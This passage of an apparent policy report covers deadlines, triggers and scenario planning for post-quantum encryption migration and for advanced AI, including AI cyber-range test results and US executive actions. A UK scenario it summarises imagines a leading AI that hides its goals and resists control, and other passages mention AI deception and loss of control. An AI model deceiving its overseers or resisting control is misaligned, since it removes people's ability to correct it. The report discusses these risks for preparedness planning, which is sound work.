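The most detailed evidence comes from GAO's October 2026 audit, which checked whether 24 agencies followed three practices based on OMB guidance from 2022: keeping a yearly inventory of vulnerable systems, identifying the money needed to replace their encryption, and testing post-quantum cryptography. Only one agency fully met any of the three, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most inventories left out some high impact systems or high value assets, the two classes that now have the earliest deadlines.

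GAO found that agencies lacked cryptography expertise, reliable processes for building inventories and finding funds, and plans for testing. Some had no automated tools to search for old encryption. The number of devices is another obstacle. Officials at one department told GAO that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million.

GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, one disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and the Department of the Interior did not respond. Officials at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, said they had always expected the inventories to become more detailed each year. That explanation is reasonable for inventories that lacked details such as the operating system, but less so for those that omitted an agency's most important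 systems.

The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, when agencies had a distant 2035 goal and a yearly reporting duty. That period ended nine months before the order, and a firmer date may get better results. Vought gave agencies 120 days, until 22 October 2026, to submit migration plans with milestones, and those plans will be a fairer test of the new deadlines. The audit is still a bad sign, because the inventory was a yearly task and the easiest part of the job. In November 2024, GAO had also found that the national strategy only partially addressed basics such as milestones and performance measures.

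Agencies may also ignore a deadline that comes without money, and the audit partly supports this objection. The order provides no funds and is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to fund it. Vought asks each agency to estimate the money and staff it needs. The first full budget those estimates could plausibly shape starts in October 2027, little more than three years before the 2030 deadline.

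To limit the cost, Vought tells agencies to combine the switch to PQC with cloud migrations and equipment replacements they have already planned. This should work for laptops and online services but will help much less with long-lived industrial equipment. Vought also wants agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that can't support PQC, which is the expensive part. An unfunded deadline can still get agencies to compile inventories and change what they buy next, but it gives them no money to replace equipment they had planned to keep.

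Suppliers may respond better than agencies because they stand to lose sales. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, publishes a list of product types in which PQC is already widely available, including web browsers, cloud platforms and messaging software. It advises organisations to buy only PQC-capable products of those types. Goldberg and Voci think the contractor rule could be the most important part of the order, since hospitals and small businesses will buy the same products.

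### Signatures and the risk of moving too early

Suppliers are much further along with post-quantum key establishment than with signatures. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, found in October 2026 that products with post-quantum key exchange were shipping while signatures lagged (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). Even Cloudflare has only recently begun to deploy post-quantum authentication.

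Replacing signatures requires more organisations to upgrade than replacing key establishment does. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate that a third party has signed, so the browser maker, the bank and the certificate issuer all have to upgrade. CISA lists many of the products involved, including certificate systems, routers and hardware security modules, among the types where PQC is not yet widely available. The two deadlines are a year apart, so agencies that finish key establishment before starting on signatures will almost certainly miss the signature deadline.

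NIST's October 2026 guidance warns that the deadlines "leave little margin". NIST estimates that past transitions took 10 to 20 years, and the end of 2030 is little more than six years after it published its standards. Agencies have to convert only their priority systems by then, but those are often the most complicated. Some technology will still miss later deadlines. EFF expects devices with certificates fixed in their hardware to be among the last to change, as some shop payment terminals were when SHA-1 was retired.

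A tight deadline can also push organisations into buying immature technology. This happened with IPsec, a protocol for linking private networks. Vendors had no common post-quantum standard, so they shipped proprietary methods that did not work together. Goldberg and Voci say this delayed migration by years. Developers of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, agreed on a single design, and deployment followed quickly. A deadline should therefore probably come after a common standard, as the 2030 date for key establishment does.

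The objection is stronger for signatures. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are still developing a new kind of web certificate to cope with the size of post-quantum signatures, and NIST may approve more signature methods. An agency that converts everything in 2028 might have to redo some of the work.

Crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly without rebuilding the system that uses it, reduces this risk. Goldberg and Voci criticised the order for not mentioning it, but Vought requires it. Under his instructions, administrators must be able to change the method by editing a settings file, without new software. This does not help with a satellite or meter whose keys are fixed in the hardware.

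Agencies can also use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. This protects against an undiscovered flaw in the new method. NIST confirms in its final report that hybrid key exchange can go through the government's product testing. But hybrids need more computing power, and Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

Agencies already have reason to replace key establishment early, because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer. Large companies have also used the new methods at scale. For most signatures, an agency could wait a year or two for better products without exposing anything, provided it finishes the replacement before a quantum computer can break the current ones. In the meantime, it can find its long-lived keys and require post-quantum cryptography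 in its contracts.

### Why AI policy has few comparable dates

AI policy has deadlines too, but they mostly govern procedures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

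None of the accord's dates depends on when AGI will arrive, which is an advantage because forecasters disagree so much. The dates resemble the first steps of the quantum order, which gave agencies 30 days to name a migration lead and 120 days to submit a plan. But the accord has no equivalent of the 2030 deadline, by which a specified protection must be in place.

Governments can set fixed deadlines for replacing encryption mainly because officials can describe the finished work. They can name the standard, list the systems and check whether each one uses it. Nobody can yet specify what keeping a highly capable AI system under control would require. If a law required "safe AGI by 2030", developers and auditors would have no definite standard to build to or test against. AI also keeps changing, so an audit completed in January may be of little use in judging a model trained in June.

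Procedural deadlines are easier to meet on paper than in substance. The agencies in GAO's audit produced inventories, but most left out important systems. An AI company could likewise hire auditors on time and then keep its strongest internal models from them. The standards due in January will matter more than the hiring date if they specify what auditors may see.

Although some AI problems have no known remedy, governments could set deadlines for preparations whose end state officials can already specify. A government could require developers to protect model weights to a named security standard by a certain year, or require its own labour ministry to have a system ready by then for paying extra unemployment benefits. As with PQC, it would base the dates on how long the work takes and how much delay it is willing to risk.

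## Triggers: acting when a specified sign appears

Most AI policy ties action to a sign instead of a date. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a specified action or review. A government that uses one doesn't have to forecast when the event will happen, but it has to notice the event and respond before the harm begins.

A complete trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, someone to measure the indicator, an action, and someone with the authority to order it. In a town's flood plan, the indicator is the height of the river, the threshold is a mark on the gauge, a water agency takes the readings, and the mayor has the legal power to order an evacuation. If any part is missing, the river can pass the mark without anyone evacuating.

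### If-then commitments

AI companies have built their safety policies around if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specified protective step if an AI system turns out to have a specified capability. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents them as a way to prepare for risks such as AI-assisted weapons development without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The commitments it describes include a promise to delay deployment if necessary.

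The newsletter Transformer credits the idea to METR, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government, among others. Companies then adopted it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text they agreed, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments*, includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments mostly encourage such safety frameworks and sometimes require them.

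Under the framework OpenAI published in December 2023, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

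In August 2026 the company had to apply this threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

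Because the threshold was only "cannot rule out," OpenAI could act without waiting for a conclusive test. But reaching the threshold did not keep the technology off the market. In November the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The threshold determines how much protection a model needs, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has provided enough.

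### How much warning a trigger needs

A trigger protects people only if its sign appears early enough. Let $w$ be the warning time, from the appearance of the sign to the start of the harm. Let $d$ be the time needed to detect the sign and agree that it is real, and $r$ the time from then until the protection works. If the sign appears today, the protection works after $d + r$ and the harm begins after $w$, so the trigger succeeds only if

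$$w > d + r$$

This condition is original reasoning modelled on Mosca's inequality, not an established planning rule. The planner has to estimate only the gap between the sign and the harm, not when the technology will arrive. For encrypted data, the planner must also add the number of years the data has to stay secret, $x$, as in Mosca's inequality, so the condition becomes $w > d + r + x$.

| Response | Warning time | Time to detect and respond | Can a trigger work? |
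|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a country's encryption | 4 years, from IBM's planned 200 logical qubits to its planned 2,000 | 7 years or more | No |
| Delay a model's release | As long as the developer will wait | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Build an evaluation institute | 7 months between two AI hacking results in 2026 | About 13 months in the UK | No |

The encryption row assumes that IBM keeps to its roadmap and that the 2033 machine can break keys. A ministry that began its seven-year migration at the end of 2029 would finish three years after that machine appeared. To protect information that must stay secret for ten years, the ministry would have needed a sign at least 17 years before the machine appeared. A sign closer to the machine's completion, such as the first break of a short key, would leave even less time.

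When the planned response is to delay a release, the developer controls the warning time. Many kinds of misuse can begin only when outsiders get the model, so a developer that tests the model before release can postpone that harm for as long as it postpones the release. Delaying the release does not prevent harm that can start inside the company, such as the theft of the model's weights.

An evaluation institute has to exist before the sign appears, partly because the institute may be the one to detect it. If a government had waited for the first of the two hacking results, in April 2026, and then built an institute as quickly as Britain did, it would have published its first tests around May 2027.

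### How quickly models have passed the tests

Both hacking results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without help. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

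AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in usage.

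The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results show how fast the underlying ability grew, but not what a member of the public could do with the released model. On 8 July the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release, and within a month OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for its successor.

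Forecasts of this growth went out of date just as quickly. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the faster trend. The first revision alone cut a planner's expected warning of an eightfold increase from 24 months to 14.

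Scores on general reasoning tests have risen as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, but leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted.

Hospitals and power companies have a little longer than these dates suggest, because most attackers don't have unrestricted access to the newest models. Attackers get similar capabilities when a developer releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap held, an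 open model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may change and that open models may not match the latest jumps. Even with those extra months, a hospital that needs a year to secure its network can't safely wait for a closed model to pass a test before it starts.

The same study points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it. A company that discovers a dangerous ability after launch can switch off a closed model, but the trigger for an open model has to work before release.

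### Disputed thresholds and worn-out tests

A threshold needs a number or a clear description, and people have to agree when a system has reached it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement on either point can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. They add that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

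OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" systems that are "hardened", and two competent testers could disagree about both words. AISI found that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, so the developer and the tester agreed in this case. The rating would be harder to settle if an outside tester found a dangerous ability and the developer, with a release planned for the following week, disagreed.

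Numerical thresholds avoid some of this, but they depend on the exact test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one. A government that had promised to act at 90 percent would have had to act if its rule named the adapted setup, but not if it named the standard one.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it on them. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If one model always fails a test and the next always passes, the test still gives a signal, but it gives no early warning and can't show how far beyond the threshold the newer model is. Whoever runs the tests would need several more of increasing difficulty in reserve, including some that no current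 model can pass.

People may also not set a threshold until models have already passed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on its list, and that companies should pause as if they had made those commitments. The argument relies on hindsight, since nobody signed such a list and a different author would have chosen different items. But Sarma and colleagues observe that models passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, and that no single one of these real milestones changed policy dramatically.

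### The American experience in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up most of a trigger for AI models with strong hacking abilities. Under Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests. Developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The purpose is partly defensive, since the government and the developer can choose partners, such as infrastructure operators, to get early access and strengthen their own security.

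| Part | OpenAI's framework | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Hacking ability | Hacking ability |
| Threshold | Public, in general terms | Classified |
| Measurer | OpenAI, with some outside testing | Federal agencies, if the developer gives access |
| Action | Stricter security and monitoring | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Authority | The company's own management | None to compel access or block a release |

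The last row is the main gap. The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, it could not have done so without a statute to rely on, and courts would quickly block an attempt.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched only days earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced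 Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned on 1 July.

The response took hours, so $r$ was very small, but nobody had agreed on the sign or the action in advance. The government acted after the models were public, and a rule aimed at foreigners cut off Americans as well. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding". In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

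The next developer, OpenAI, was more cautious. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to start that way. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of export controls had turned a voluntary programme into a compulsory one. The think tank opposes the administration, and the paper's suggestion that officials were punishing Anthropic is harder to establish than the rest. But OpenAI's statement supports the central claim, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The concern also crosses party lines. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool. It preferred the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed a Commerce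 Department centre to do since 2024.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, lists basic points that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

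The government can reasonably keep its hacking test questions secret, because developers could train models on them. But it could still publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal. Without that information, developers cannot plan a release around the process, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies equally.

The order also does little about models that a company keeps for its own use. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release and never begin without one. OpenAI's August announcement shows that a company may find a dangerous ability well before launch. The public learned of that ability because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

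Congress could grant the missing authority. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets a president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, so a government that wants this power would do better to seek it before the next emergency.

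### Choosing the signs in advance

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for AI: a system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either occurs, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is a long way off.

Neither threshold is precise enough to use yet. The proposal doesn't specify how reliably models must complete two-week projects (80 working hours). Under the earlier extrapolation of task lengths, they would reach 80 percent success between about the start and end of 2028, and a lower required rate would bring the date forward. "Half of AI research" could refer to hours, tasks or cost, and only the companies can measure it directly. Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figure because of competition and fear of regulation.

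They also list five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, measurable economic benefits, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. Parts of the list soon became outdated. Early in 2026 they described models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously", which the Zero Energy results contradict. The RAND researchers anticipated this problem and warned that annual assessments will be too slow if progress is fast. A review held every January would not have covered the April and November hacking results until the following year.

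They caution against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify, people will dispute what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. These are good reasons not to commit in advance to something expensive or hard to reverse, such as a tax reform. They are less convincing for a short delay to a release, which does relatively little harm if the alarm proves false. The June withdrawal also shows that leaving everything to judgement has drawbacks. It might be sensible to make the quick, reversible steps automatic and have the same sign start a review of the larger ones.

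Quantum computing needs its own list of triggers. The signs below are examples based on the milestones in the earlier estimates, and each response assumes that migration is already under way.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 logical qubits complete a million Toffoli gates without a fatal error | Error correction works at scale, though an attack on elliptic curves still needs about 12 times the qubits and up to 90 times the gates | Bring forward the 2035 deadline for remaining systems |
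| Several companies pass DARPA's hardware tests | Reviewers with confidential data find the machines credible | Spend reserve funds on the slowest replacements |
| A new attack design needs a tenth of the qubits | On the earlier assumptions, the machine arrives about five years sooner | Review every deadline after 2030 |
| A quantum computer breaks a 32-bit elliptic-curve key | A CRQC may follow very soon | Switch off old methods wherever PQC is installed |

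The first sign has to specify the number of operations because a count of logical qubits alone is too easy to reach. The experiment by Harvard, MIT and QuEra already produced 96 logical qubits, so four more would meet a threshold of 100 without bringing an attack much closer. Google and Cloudflare have in effect acted on the third sign, since both moved their targets to 2029 after new research. These signs are useful for speeding up a migration, but their absence is a poor reason to postpone one, because none of them would be visible if a state built the machine in secret.

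## Plans meant to work whatever the date

A government with no reliable forecast, and perhaps no warning sign, still has to decide what to fund this year. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two approaches. Under "predict-then-act", planners rank dangers by how likely and harmful they seem, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Under "monitor-and-adapt", they start with measures that would help in many possible futures and change course as they learn which one is arriving.

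### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is an example of predict-then-act planning. It is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a bad but plausible version of each of 95 risks and linked scenarios. They score its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2 percent) to 5 (above 25 percent) and its impact from 1 to 5 across seven kinds of harm.

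Both scores depend on how far ahead officials look. In 2021, they included a risk in the register only if it might occur within two years, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a report by a UK House of Lords committee. They now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but still only two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. AI has no score of its own. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over many years, and covers it in a separate report, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Officials must still consider how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies in the register.

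A two-year window is too short for assessing a danger that takes more than two years to prepare for. On the curve Shaw fitted to the expert survey, the chance of a CRQC is about 1.5 percent within two years, which would score 3 for likelihood, and 28 percent within ten years, which would score 5. A ministry that needs seven years to replace its encryption can't wait for the two-year score to rise before it starts.

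The best-known failure of the British system had a different cause. Officials ranked pandemics correctly but prepared for the wrong one, so a better forecast of the date would not have helped much. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020, and officials believed other governments saw their method as a "gold standard". A speaker in the House of Lords (2023) recalled that they had expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths. By then, COVID-19 had caused some 211,000. Mengesha and colleagues say the influenza preparations did not allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms.

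British practice has since moved some way towards the other approach. The register now includes "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The government also keeps stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in many emergencies, and in 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities.

### Five versions of 2030

Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future and ask how a policy would fare in each. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the British government's current set of AI scenarios, and departments use it to test their plans.

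The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the ones that made little sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 update, the office rewrote the scenarios around six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

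| World in 2030 | What AI can do | Economy and jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Little growth, few job losses | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Modest growth, considerable job losses | Attackers mostly outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | A boom, with many new jobs | Allies share safety standards |
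| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Recession-level unemployment, profits go abroad | AI is mostly safe, but serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Fast growth, even higher unemployment | The leading AI hides its goals and resists control |

The office gives no likelihoods for these worlds. It also leaves out any response by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. It generally assumes that people will adopt AI more widely as it improves, but accepts that laws, distrust or limited access could prevent this. The scenarios don't specify which powers or staff a government would need in each world, which Mengesha and colleagues set out to do.

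The scenarios' lowest setting for AI capability may already be too low. At that setting, AI in 2030 supports scientific discovery but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. In September, three months after the scenarios came out, AI apparently solved a mathematical problem of a kind that researchers had expected to remain unsolved until the 2050s.

The health department has used the scenarios to test its strategy. It assumed that advanced AI would arrive and kept only the last three scenarios in the table, because it mainly wanted to know how the health service would use such systems. This is a sensible way to save time, but it amounts to a forecast that advanced AI will arrive, so the exercise can't show how much money the department would waste if AI progress slowed.

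### Testing policies against many futures

Six uncertainties with just two possible outcomes each make 64 combinations, so five scenarios cover only a small part of the range. Robust decision making (RDM) uses a computer to test policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) applies it to a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

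Planners first list the policies they could adopt. For example, a ministry sending files that must stay secret for ten years could finish replacing its encryption by the end of 2030 or by the end of 2035.

They then generate futures by varying whatever they are unsure about, which in this example is the inputs to the earlier two-curve calculation. The machines double in size every 1, 2 or 2.5 years, the number of qubits required for an attack halves every 1.5, 4, 8 or 20 years, and the delay before a machine is fault-tolerant is 2, 5 or 12 years. Combining these values gives 36 futures, in which a working machine arrives between about 2034 and 2060.

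The next step is to score every policy in every future. In this example, a policy fails if the machine arrives while files sent under the old encryption are still sensitive.

| Policy | Failures in 36 futures | Failures if the work runs three years late |
|---|---|---|
| Replace everything by end of 2035 | 17 | 26 |
| Replace everything by end of 2030 | 10 | 13 |
| Protect the most sensitive files by end of 2027, the rest by 2030 | 5 (most sensitive files) | 10 (most sensitive files) |

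Planners then look for what the failures have in common. The 2030 policy fails only when engineers build a fault-tolerant machine within five years and one of the two trends moves at its fastest rate, with machines doubling every year or the requirement halving every 18 months.

They use that information to revise the policy, then test it again. The last row of the table shows one such revision, which halves the number of failures for the ministry's most sensitive files. Even if the work on those files ran three years late, they would be no worse off than under the 2030 policy.

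Finally, planners set signposts, which are developments that would show which kind of future they are in. The 2030 policy fails in five of six futures if the requirement keeps halving about every 18 months, as it has since 2010, and the fault-tolerance delay is five years or less. The first condition already holds, so the ministry should watch how quickly engineers get error correction working on large machines.

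Ten failures in the table's 36 futures doesn't mean a 28 percent chance of failure, because some of the futures are much more likely than others. A real study would include the cost of each policy and many more uncertainties.

### Adaptive pathways and Dutch flood planning

Planners can use RDM to choose a policy now and adaptive policy pathways to plan when to replace it. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the pathways method in 2013, with water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Mengesha and colleagues name Dutch flood planning among the fields that use this kind of approach.

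For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it will stop being good enough. They then identify which other measures could replace it and which of today's choices would rule out those replacements.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a flood barrier can cope with a 50-centimetre rise in sea level and takes 20 years to replace. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the barrier lasts 100 years, and work on the new one must start once the sea has risen 40 centimetres. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, the barrier lasts 50 years, and work must start at 30 centimetres. Planners don't have to know today which rate is right, because they can measure the sea as it rises. In the meantime, they can stop anyone from building on the land that a larger barrier would need.

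This method suits sea-level rise because the sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it. AI can gain a dangerous ability within months, and a state could keep a quantum computer secret, so planners may not notice that a measure has stopped working until it is too late to replace it. They can still keep later options open. Crypto-agility does this for encryption. A labour ministry could do the same by building a benefits system that can handle ten times as many claims, without yet raising any payments.

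### Choosing by regret

Few policies are best in every future, so planners need a rule for choosing between them. One common rule uses regret, which is how much worse a policy performs than the best available policy would have in the same future. Planners using this rule choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

The table applies this rule to preparing for AGI. All the costs are invented. Each cost in the table is government spending plus the damage the country suffers, in billions of pounds, with regrets in brackets. "General capacity", which means measures such as trained staff, model testing and emergency powers, costs £10 billion, and the full programme costs £30 billion.

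| Policy | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (60) | 40 (15) | 5 (0) | 60 |
| Build general capacity | 60 (20) | 25 (0) | 12 (7) | 20 |
| Full early programme | 40 (0) | 35 (10) | 32 (27) | 27 |

General capacity wins, although it is the best policy for only one of the three dates.

Assigning probabilities to the three dates can change the choice of plan. If the chances are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the full programme has the lowest average cost, at £37.7 billion against £44.7 billion for general capacity. If they are 5, 15 and 80 percent, waiting has the lowest, at £15 billion against £16.4 billion for the next cheapest plan. With these costs, waiting can be the cheapest choice only if the chance of AGI arriving as late as 2050 is above 68 percent. A minister may be able to judge whether the chance is above that figure without knowing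 it exactly.

A weakness of the regret rule is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the options also include a ban on AI in important industries, which reduces economic growth every year until AGI arrives and so costs £25 billion, £60 billion or £120 billion, depending on the date. The ban's largest regret is £115 billion, so the government would reject it. But the ban is the cheapest policy if AGI arrives in 2028, so including it raises the largest regret of general capacity to £35 billion, while that of the full programme stays at £27 billion. The government would now choose the full programme, although its costs are the same as before.

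### A pilot of capability-based planning for AI

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis. Defence and emergency planners have used it for years, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot applying it to AI.

The scenarios were chosen to cover four kinds of crisis. Each kind was described along three axes with two settings each, giving eight combinations. The aim was to make the scenarios as varied as possible, however likely each one was. When several fitted the same combination, the more severe were chosen.

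| Crisis | Axes |
|---|---|
| People lose control of an AI system | Few or many have access; the harm is tangible or not; AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself |
| A small group uses AI to gain power | Someone intends the outcome or not; the user is authorised or not; AI acts alone or needs human approval |
| AI contributes to a biological threat | Someone intends the outcome or not; the user is authorised or not; few or many have access |
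| AI contributes to a cyberattack | Someone intends the outcome or not; few or many have access; AI acts alone or needs human approval |

They also listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters put a capability through three yes-or-no gates:

- Applicable: the scenario creates a need for it.
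- Deployable: a competent government could improvise it in time.
- Necessary: the response would fail without it, and there is no realistic substitute.

The researchers then scored each capability separately, from 1 to 3, for its effectiveness and for the side effects of using it. From these scores, they calculated how often each capability passed five decision rules, each representing a strategy a government might follow.

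| Rule | A capability passes if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | Helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

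Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, and almost all of them placed mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

The exception was "decisive only", the one rule that set a higher standard for effectiveness. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use came first with 32 percent. The other four rules gave similar rankings partly because they all require a capability to help "at least partly". A government would therefore still have to decide whether it wants measures that are often useful or ones that could end a crisis.

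Raters also judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities they assessed would mostly need preparation in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were essential, so a government that had built most of them might still fail. Existing institutions could cope better with biological and cyber threats.

All of these results are tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. They had to guess how well a government would do things no government has tried. Completing the pilot would require rating all 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, preferably with several independent experts rating each pair. Even then, the ranking would not show how much to spend on each capability or when to buy it.

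Mengesha and colleagues recommend that a government decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little and seem worthwhile even if the ratings turn out to be wrong.

### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives, and by the evidence that should prompt a government to act.

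| Policy | What it assumes about the date | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hire technical experts, test models, track progress, hold international talks | Nothing | Now |
| Fund research, training and computing infrastructure | Nothing | Continuously, because stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Impose strict safety requirements soon | AGI is near | When a model shows a dangerous ability |
| Wait to see how jobs change before helping workers adjust | AGI is some way off | When wages or employment change |

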